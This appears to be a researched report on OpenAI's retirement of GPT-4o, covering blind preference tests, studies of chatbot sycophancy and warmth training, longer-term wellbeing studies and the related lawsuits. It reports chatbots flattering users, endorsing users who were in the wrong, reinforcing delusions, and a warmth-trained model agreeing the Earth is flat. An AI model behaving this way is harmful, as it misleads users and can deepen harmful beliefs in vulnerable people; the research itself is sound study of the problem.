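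Results from the summer conflict, partly because "GPT-5" was the name of several models. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported that GPT-5 scored 87 points for safety, the highest of any model, on Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, the test on which Kirgis and colleagues based theirs. On Spiral-Bench, GPT-4o told a user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." But the poor August results that Kirgis and colleagues compared with their own also came from Spiral-Bench, and those were for the chat version of GPT-5. The score of 87 was probably for the thinking version. A user who typed a message into ChatGPT that month would usually have got the chat version.

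### Which answers did people prefer in blind tests?

A user who already resents losing GPT-4o may find its replacement cold no matter what it writes. Blind tests remove this problem by hiding which model wrote each answer.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran the most informative comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It paid 490 vetted evaluators to hold 850 conversations on subjects where personality matters, such as venting, casual chat and sensitive life advice. The evaluators wrote their own prompts and saw replies labelled only "Model A" and "Model B", in random order. The replies came through the API from GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5.

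Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie. Surge AI calls this a slight preference in one place and a clear one in another. "Slight" is more accurate, because if evaluators were evenly divided, a gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly 13% of the time.

The difference in flattery was much clearer. Evaluators marked sycophancy as a problem in 9% of conversations with GPT-4o and 2% of those with GPT-5. These figures probably understate how often the models flattered people, because evaluators were looking for faults and may not have counted praise they enjoyed.

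Evaluators also partly supported the complaint about coldness. They rated GPT-4o as more emotionally intelligent and less robotic than GPT-5, though they flagged both models as robotic more than half the time. One wrote that GPT-4o had "intuited the vulnerability implicit in the prompt", and that GPT-5 had met a need for logic but not for connection. GPT-5 was better at asking follow-up questions, which made some evaluators feel it was listening, though it tended to use the same formula each time.

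The best reply depended on what the person wanted. One evaluator complained about their lack of success in dating. GPT-4o offered reassurance, including "you're worthy of love, just as you are", while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator had wanted practical advice and preferred GPT-5. Someone who wanted to vent might have preferred GPT-4o's answer. Evaluators often criticised both models for offering solutions to people who only wanted a listener.

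An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could compare the models blind over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. VentureBeat gives no totals, and these people had chosen both to take the test and to share their results, so they may not represent users in general. The developer had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart, but this removed some of the differences that people had complained about.

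In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi chose GPT-5 in 11 rounds of a 20-round comparison and GPT-4o in nine. The answers were often essentially the same, and thezvi usually disliked both.

A much larger set of votes favoured GPT-4o. On LMArena, visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In October, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in joint second place for text, based on 40,052 votes, and the chat version of GPT-5 in tenth. The March version was probably GG, one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic.

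The preference was probably small. In LMArena's separate ranking for questions about images, GPT-4o led the chat version of GPT-5 by 22 points, which implies winning about 53% of the votes between them. LMArena's voters are self-selected and ask about coding and mathematics as well as personal matters, so a high rank there doesn't measure warmth.

Together, these votes suggest that most people would have noticed only a modest difference between the models' answers. Strong preferences among a minority could still have led to an intense protest. If 5% of users had strongly preferred GPT-4o and the rest had been evenly split, GPT-4o would have won a blind vote by only 52.5% to 47.5%. But with 700 million weekly users, that 5% would be 35 million people.

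### Memory, long conversations and familiarity

Most of these blind comparisons asked people to judge single answers, but many protesters had talked to GPT-4o for months. The main comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 also left out memory, which OpenAI had linked to sycophancy in some cases. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next, and they say they could not test memory. Keeman and Keeman used the API and started each script as a new conversation.

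*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by testing models on transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, helped put the researchers in touch with participants. The researchers divided the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages, gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and examined its reply. Each new test went back to the original transcript, so a model never had to deal with the consequences of its own replies. OpenAI and Google partly funded the work.

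Every model Moore and colleagues tested was less sycophantic and less delusional than the chatbots in the original transcripts, even GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals. They had expected some improvement because they had selected conversations that went badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad conversation will tend to go better. But they say the gap may also reflect things missing from their test, including memory, the system prompt and differences between versions of GPT-4o. Tests like this could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone who uses it every day.

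They also found that newer models were not better in every respect. With GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, delusional behaviour became more common when the researchers supplied more of the earlier conversation, and the model discouraged violence less often. Vasan had noticed a similar weakness in GPT-5.

GPT-5's scores from August 2025 are a poor guide to ChatGPT today. OpenAI has since released several models, each with its own training, including the one described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a note on that model's alignment tests, the company warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

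Familiarity is harder to test than memory. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year may notice changes that a paid evaluator comparing two unlabelled answers would miss. The same person might also find any new model cold at first, even one that strangers rated as warmer. To tell which explains the complaints, researchers would need to switch some regular users to a new model without telling them, keep their memories and chat histories in place, and see whether their complaints faded over several weeks. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on ChatGPT. OpenAI did try GPT-5 on real users before launch, and its system card reports how often the model was sycophantic in those trials, but not whether people found it cold.

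## Do people prefer chatbots that flatter them, and can a chatbot be warm without flattering?

In most experiments, people rate a chatbot that takes their side somewhat higher than one that criticises them, and many do not notice the flattery. But they do not always want more flattery, and praise combined with constant agreement can seem fake. A chatbot can be both warm and candid if it is instructed to be both. Training a model to be warmer also seems to make it more agreeable, although researchers dispute how much of the resulting loss of accuracy comes from the warmth.

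### Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots endorse users' actions. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act.

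They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the others got one that did not.

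The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on 7-point scales.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
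| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For real conflicts, this made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. It also changed what people wrote to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

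In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person, but it influenced their view of the dispute about equally either way. Labeling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

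These experiments compared approval only with disapproval, because the researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. This makes it hard to tell how much flattery hardened people's views and how much criticism softened them. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants had probably behaved well, and a chatbot that told them so did them no harm.

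*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by several of the same researchers, describes another study, of 1,099 people, that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at considering that person's perspective, than people who had talked to the neutral one. This result and the earlier one can both be correct, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right. But criticism may well account for part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

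### How much flattery do people want?

In a more direct test of preference from the same paper, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. Some people evidently want criticism, and nearly half preferred something other than the flattering one.

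The neutral chatbot in this experiment was more reserved than an ordinary one. Models tend to affirm users by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validation left in each reply. The experiment shows that people prefer flattery to almost no flattery, but not that they want more than chatbots already provide.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the default, did not specify a manner. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was right 82% of the time under the accuracy instructions, 60% under the default and 9% under the strongly sycophantic instructions.

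They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people each got feedback from one version on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings.

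If this result is typical, a developer would lose users' approval by making a chatbot validate them less than usual, but gain almost none by making it validate them more. However, each version had only about 50 users in each study, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

The accurate version did not help people much either. Another AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded their final emails without knowing which version had given the feedback, and rated them no better. Participants changed their minds about equally often in all four groups, though those who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions. The emails were short complaints about the wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, so there may have been little to fix, even with very candid feedback.

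*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three large collections of human ratings in which people had chosen between two answers. The chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied on validation, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. Sharma and colleagues had found that people favour answers that match their beliefs, but some of that preference may be for a chatbot that agrees with them when they are right.

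People can also lose trust in a chatbot that agrees with them when they are wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with help from a model, which gave some of them false answers that matched what they seemed to believe. Those participants relied on the model only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group. The model's errors were factual, and people can often check facts. The strongest evidence that people like flattery comes from personal questions, such as whether you were right to stop speaking to your brother, where the answer is much harder to check.

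### When do people notice flattery?

Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not seem to notice the sycophancy, and they often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the replies also had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. Someone who thinks a chatbot has weighed his business plan fairly has more reason to mortgage his house to fund it than someone who knows the chatbot praises every plan.

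Flattery is easier to spot when it comes with a lot of praise, according to an experiment in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025). Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss driverless cars with chatbots based on GPT-4o. Half got a chatbot that praised them, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and half got a neutral, professional one. Within each half, some chatbots adopted the participant's opinion and others kept presenting both sides. Sun and Wang then asked whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please, and turned the answers into an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

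| Chatbot's tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more so. Of the people who talked to the complimentary, agreeing chatbot, 26 doubted its sincerity, including one who called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man". A man who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot noticed that it seemed to agree with him, but decided this was because he was making good points. That chatbot was also the most likely of the four to maintain or strengthen people's original opinions.

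This could help explain why so many people mocked the April update. GPT-4o was already friendly, and the update made it praise people extravagantly while agreeing with them, the combination that seemed least sincere in Sun and Wang's experiment. The result also suggests a risk for developers who respond by removing only the compliments, because agreement without praise may be harder to recognize as flattery. The man with the board-game business might find the curt reply "The plan is sound, proceed" more convincing than being told he is a visionary.

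The experiment is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The pattern in the table was barely statistically significant (p = 0.033) and comes from one conversation on one topic. Participants also rated the two tones as almost equally complimentary, at 4.97 and 4.81 out of 7. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, which may explain part of the result. Praise did not only reduce trust. It gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which went with higher trust, but when the chatbot also agreed with them, the effect of praise on authenticity went with lower trust.

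Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in their first experiment, which used sycophantic and critical replies written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Sycophancy increased people's trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the style was warm. If the analysis used the neutral style as its baseline, as seems likely, the increase was about 0.6 points in that style and close to zero in the warm one. This result was also barely statistically significant, and people still said they would return to the warm, sycophantic chatbot for advice, so they can apparently enjoy talking to a chatbot even if they doubt its sincerity.

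Some people catch flattery on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users noticed replies kept opening with words such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Some tested ChatGPT by submitting writing whose quality they already knew, comparing its answer with other sources, or asking again while pretending to be somebody else. Repeated praise is easy to notice, but the tests require a user who is already suspicious. They would also be difficult to use in a private quarrel, where there is no other source to consult.

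### Does training a model to be warmer make it agree more?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested GPT-4o and four smaller models with public weights. They took 3,667 replies from a public archive of real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies and tested it on questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

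The warmer models made more mistakes, especially when a user was sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

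In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them. The warm model expresses sympathy, then agrees that the Earth is flat.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was really responsible. They trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The warm models' answers were shorter, but this explained very little of the difference in errors.

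It is surprising that training a model to use a warmer tone should change what it says about the shape of the Earth, because the rewritten replies were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 against them. One possible explanation is that models first learn from human writing, and people who want to be kind often soften bad news, avoid contradicting a friend or tell a white lie. A model may therefore have learned to associate a caring tone with agreement, so training it to sound caring also makes it more likely to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters could strengthen this association if they prefer warmth to correctness when the two conflict.

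Another, simpler explanation may be that the warm rewrites also contained validating language. A model that learns to say "You're right to feel that way" very often might start saying "You're right" when it shouldn't.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the finding about accuracy. They point out that the earlier study never trained a model on the conversations in their original tone. A cold rewrite also changes the tone, so it does not show how training on the unaltered conversations would affect accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same archive, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table gives their accuracy on the test of common misconceptions.

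| Model | Before training | After training on the original replies | After training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3 | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |

On this test, training on the warm rewrites lowered the models' scores no more than training on the original conversations did. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training data, which were long chats, and the test, which asked single factual questions. But the warm rewrites lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by another four points on a general-knowledge quiz, so they do not fully rule out warmth as a cause.

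The two studies may have reached different results mainly because they used models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues' three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small models seem to lose other abilities more easily during extra training, and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one that got worse on broad knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three larger models, and the conversations alone did no comparable damage to them. Settling the question would require training large models on the replies in their original tone.

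Shi and colleagues' results are a reasonable challenge to the claim that warmth makes models less accurate in general, but a weak challenge to the claim that it makes them more likely to endorse a user's mistakes. Before any extra training, their three models chose the non-sycophantic answer on only about 4–6% of the questions in the sycophancy test, so warmth could hardly have made them worse.

One result in the later study conflicts with the earlier one. Adding an emotional message to a question made its models slightly less sycophantic, usually by no more than three percentage points, whereas the warm models in the earlier study had done worst with sad users.

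### Can a chatbot be warm and candid?

Researchers have several times got warm, candid replies from chatbots by asking for them. Cheng and colleagues had an AI write critical replies in a friendly, informal style, and these moved people towards admitting fault about as effectively as those in a machine-like style, so a caring tone need not weaken criticism. A colder tone would not have protected anyone from bad advice either, because sycophantic replies misled people about equally in both styles.

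People can also like a chatbot that compliments them and still offers other viewpoints. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it kept presenting both sides. One woman who used it said she liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints to get my mind thinking."

Instructions don't reliably produce this result, however. Shi and colleagues tried eight sets of them on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Llama. One set told the model to be warm only when a message was emotional and direct when it was factual. With that set, GPT-4o-mini largely kept its accuracy in mathematics and did best on the general-knowledge quiz, while an instruction to be warm all the time lowered both scores. But even with the most effective instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%.

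Shi and colleagues also tried training models to match their tone to the task, using a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine, a firm one for users with mistaken opinions and a warm one for people who wanted emotional support. After this training, Llama resisted sycophancy on 9.6% of questions, up from 3.7%, though it was still extremely sycophantic. When it was trained on the same tasks with a warm tone throughout, the figure stayed at 3.7%. Matching the tone also made Llama worse at writing code, and it did not reliably make the models more empathetic.

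Sorting messages by subject has a weakness, because people mix feelings and facts in the same message. The man with the board-game business is excited about his plan and wrong about his costs, and he needs an answer that deals with both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of honest disagreement from people who do it well, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They consider it an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

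### Liking an answer, approving of it later and benefiting from it

Most of the ratings in these experiments come from people who have just finished a conversation. A person can like an answer then and regret following it later, or can go on approving of advice that has harmed them. The man with the board-game business would probably enjoy being told to go ahead. After a year of losing $6 on every rental, he might wish the chatbot had mentioned postage, or he might blame the postal service and still be grateful for the chatbot's encouragement.

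*RLHS* (2025) compared two shopping assistants, one trained on people's immediate ratings and the other on ratings that took into account a simulation of what would happen after the purchase. Participants used an assistant, decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning more about how the decision would have turned out. At first, they were marginally more satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate ratings. After learning about the outcome, they were more satisfied with the other assistant, and fewer of its users regretted their decision.

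Ratings from real users fit this pattern, though less cleanly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which a chatbot might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was lower where there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgments, and many of those users expressed regret. It is unknown how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. Still, a company that trains on thumbs-up clicks will collect many of them before users have any reason to regret the advice. OpenAI's A/B test of HH had a similar limitation, since it recorded what people liked and whether they came back.

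Finding out whether people are better off requires following them for longer. In the longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks or did not use one. Many of the topics involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that flattery could plausibly do harm. People with a sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation than those with a neutral one, and found the chatbot more helpful. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

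They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers think friends compared poorly with a chatbot that seemed to understand everything at once. The sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, make them less intellectually humble or leave them feeling less understood by other people, and their overall mood was no different. The experiment found no evidence that flattery seriously harmed the average user or that its pleasures lasted beyond the conversation, though three weeks may be too short for larger effects to emerge.

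OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer study of ChatGPT users, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It followed 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes.

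This does not show that heavy use harmed them. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot and different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. Loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more, and heavy use may then have left them less time for friends. The study also did not test flattery, so it cannot show whether a more candid chatbot would have been better for the heaviest users.

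Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing warmth over time in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and acted like a friend. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

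People liked the moderately friendly version best and were put off by the most intense one. At the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to like the colder versions more. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. A developer who tested these models for a day would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy the friendlier ones after a month.

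People who had a friendlier version of the chatbot became sadder over the weeks about their conversations ending, even though they enjoyed it less and felt less understood by it than they had at the start. Kirk and colleagues compare this to psychologists' distinction between liking something and wanting it. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers also ran a second trial in which 1,506 people used the chatbot only once, and found no sign that a month of conversations had improved anyone's psychological or social health.

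## Why did OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeed?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and has not brought it back, even though Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around that date, at a higher level than in August 2025. But by February most people had been using other models for six months, and OpenAI had already met many of the demands behind the first protest. It also had a stronger reason not to give way, because families were suing it over harm they blamed on ChatGPT.

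### GPT-4o's last six months in ChatGPT

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, Altman said the company would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Over the following months, OpenAI gave subscribers more reasons to switch to newer models, starting with a warmer version of GPT-5 in mid-August. It also limited what GPT-4o could do for subscribers who kept using it.

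Wu records that on 2 September OpenAI announced ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, subscribers noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they talked to GPT-4o about their feelings. On 27 September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-chat. Users started a petition asking OpenAI to stop passing other models off as GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

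OpenAI had a reasonable case for routing these conversations. In outside tests that autumn, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, and a person in danger may not have picked the model most likely to help. But people who had paid for GPT-4o so they could talk about their feelings now found it least dependable in those conversations. Software that looks for distress will also flag some ordinary sadness, or a sad scene in a novel, as an emergency. Wu classified 4,540 posts as mainly about interventions like this one and 3,861 as mainly about notice periods and other arrangements for replacing the model.

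In late October Altman took questions on a livestream, and those about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Many came from people who feared they would lose the model because of new mental-health safeguards. Altman said that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He hoped OpenAI would eventually build models that people liked more, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished. But he promised that paying adults could keep using GPT-4o, at least for now, and OpenAI kept that promise for about three months.

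In November, there were signs that GPT-4o might not last. OpenAI told developers that in February it would remove the API entry that tracked ChatGPT's version of the model. On 6 November roon, the OpenAI employee who had been alarmed by users' messages in August, posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and expressed hope that it would die soon. Wu says the post was later deleted.

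The strength of the campaign to save GPT-4o doesn't show whether the model was harmful. VentureBeat reported an argument that the campaign was evidence against the model, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. That may be true of some campaigners, but patients also fight to keep medicines that work.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to reproduce what people had liked about GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI says feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1, which came out in November, and its successor, GPT-5.2. The company worked on both models' personality and their support for creative work. It also let users choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

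A warmth control is a sensible response to the complaint that GPT-5 was curt. It lets the man with the board-game business choose a kinder tone without OpenAI imposing it on everyone else. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether a warmer setting also makes the model more likely to approve of his loan.

The controls were less useful to people who missed something other than GPT-4o's tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that GPT-4o's supporters found GPT-5.2 harder to connect with, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Choosing a friendlier style would presumably not remove those guardrails.

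### OpenAI's stated reasons and the *Journal*'s report

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two reasons for the timing: the improvements to personality and customisation were in place, and the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but did not mention harm caused by GPT-4o.

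According to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the *Journal*, officials also said in internal meetings that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-4o partly because it had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. The officials said the company preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

Both accounts are probably true. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 on the same day, so it was clearing out old models. Concern about harm would help explain why it did not again make an exception for GPT-4o, as it had in August. The *Journal*'s sources are anonymous, but their account fits Altman's public remarks in October. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o, which gave it an obvious reason not to say publicly that it could not make the model safe.

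Harm to users may not fully explain the retirement, because OpenAI left older versions of GPT-4o available to developers even though researchers had found the model's bad behaviour more intense through the API than in the app. The company may have worried less about the API because few people in distress would use it directly and developers can add their own safeguards.

The evidence about GPT-4o's effects on people was still mostly testimony. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, told the *Journal* that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, so it would probably account for most cases collected from that period even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

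Testimony in GPT-4o's favour has the same limits. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025 and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Nobody can know what he would have done without it, or whether another model would have helped him as much. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides. OpenAI said it had consulted its council on well-being about how to support users attached to its models.

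Lawyers for people suing OpenAI said their lawsuits were partly responsible for GPT-4o's retirement. Families had begun suing in August 2025, and seven more cases followed in November. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT foster dependency through its memory, humanlike manner and "heightened sycophancy", and released it without reasonable safety testing. News reports, including Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), said a judge had brought 13 cases together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, lists 12 and temporarily leaves out another because the court had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. The order decides only how the court will handle the cases and makes no finding on whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. By 1 December there were 33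 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last years.

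### How many people were 0.1% of users?

OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1% represented, or whether it meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users or of some larger group. The number of people depends heavily on which group it meant.

| Assumed total | Basis | 0.1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure for daily users | 100,000 |
| 343 million | 800 million weekly users, each active on three days a week on average | 343,000 |
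| 800 million | OpenAI's weekly users in October 2025 | 800,000 |

The lowest figure is almost certainly too low. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, it would average about 114 million users a day (800 million ÷ 7) even if each person used it on only one day a week. Many people use it more often, so the true daily total must be higher. The middle row depends on a guess about how often people return, but it agrees with the *Journal*, which wrote that 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

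A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only on other days. If 343,000 people chose it each day and each person used it two days a week, about 1.2 million people would have used it in a week.

The total includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. Suppose one user in 20 pays for ChatGPT. Then out of every 1,000 users, 50 could choose GPT-4o and one did so on a given day, or 2% of those who could. Even if every subscriber had chosen it every day, its share of all users would have been 5%.

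By February 2026, subscribers who wanted GPT-4o also had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. Most people stick with an app's default, which was GPT-4o until August 2025 and then GPT-5 and its successors. OpenAI's announcement said usage had "shifted" to GPT-5.2, but much of that shift must have happened when OpenAI changed the default, whatever people thought of the new model.

A petition launched on 2 February made some of these objections. According to QbitAI, it argued that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

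The 0.1% figure does suggest how many people would have to change a daily habit if GPT-4o disappeared, which is a fair thing for a company to consider before it drops a product. But it is weak evidence of how many people would have preferred GPT-4o if both models had been equally easy to reach, and it doesn't show how much the remaining users would mind losing it. Altman had warned in August that usage would decide the model's future, but OpenAI controlled the conditions that determined how much people used it.

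### What had changed since August?

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Who lost GPT-4o | Everyone who used it as the default, including free users | Subscribers who had gone on choosing it |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with a router that failed on the first day | GPT-5.2, with a choice of styles and a warmth control |
| Lawsuits by users and families | Began later that month | At least 12 in California |

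The size and make-up of the affected group probably mattered most. In August, the people who loved GPT-4o protested alongside users with more practical complaints about things like usage limits and the router. OpenAI dealt with many of those complaints within days, so the users who had made them had little reason to protest again six months later. Those who remained were more committed to GPT-4o itself, which would explain how a smaller group could produce more posts.

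OpenAI was also better prepared. Turley had been surprised in August by how attached people were to GPT-4o. Before the second attempt, according to the *Journal*, staff discussed how to announce the retirement respectfully and expected some users to be upset. Because OpenAI already knew about the attachment in February and had decided to go ahead anyway, another protest was less likely to change its mind.

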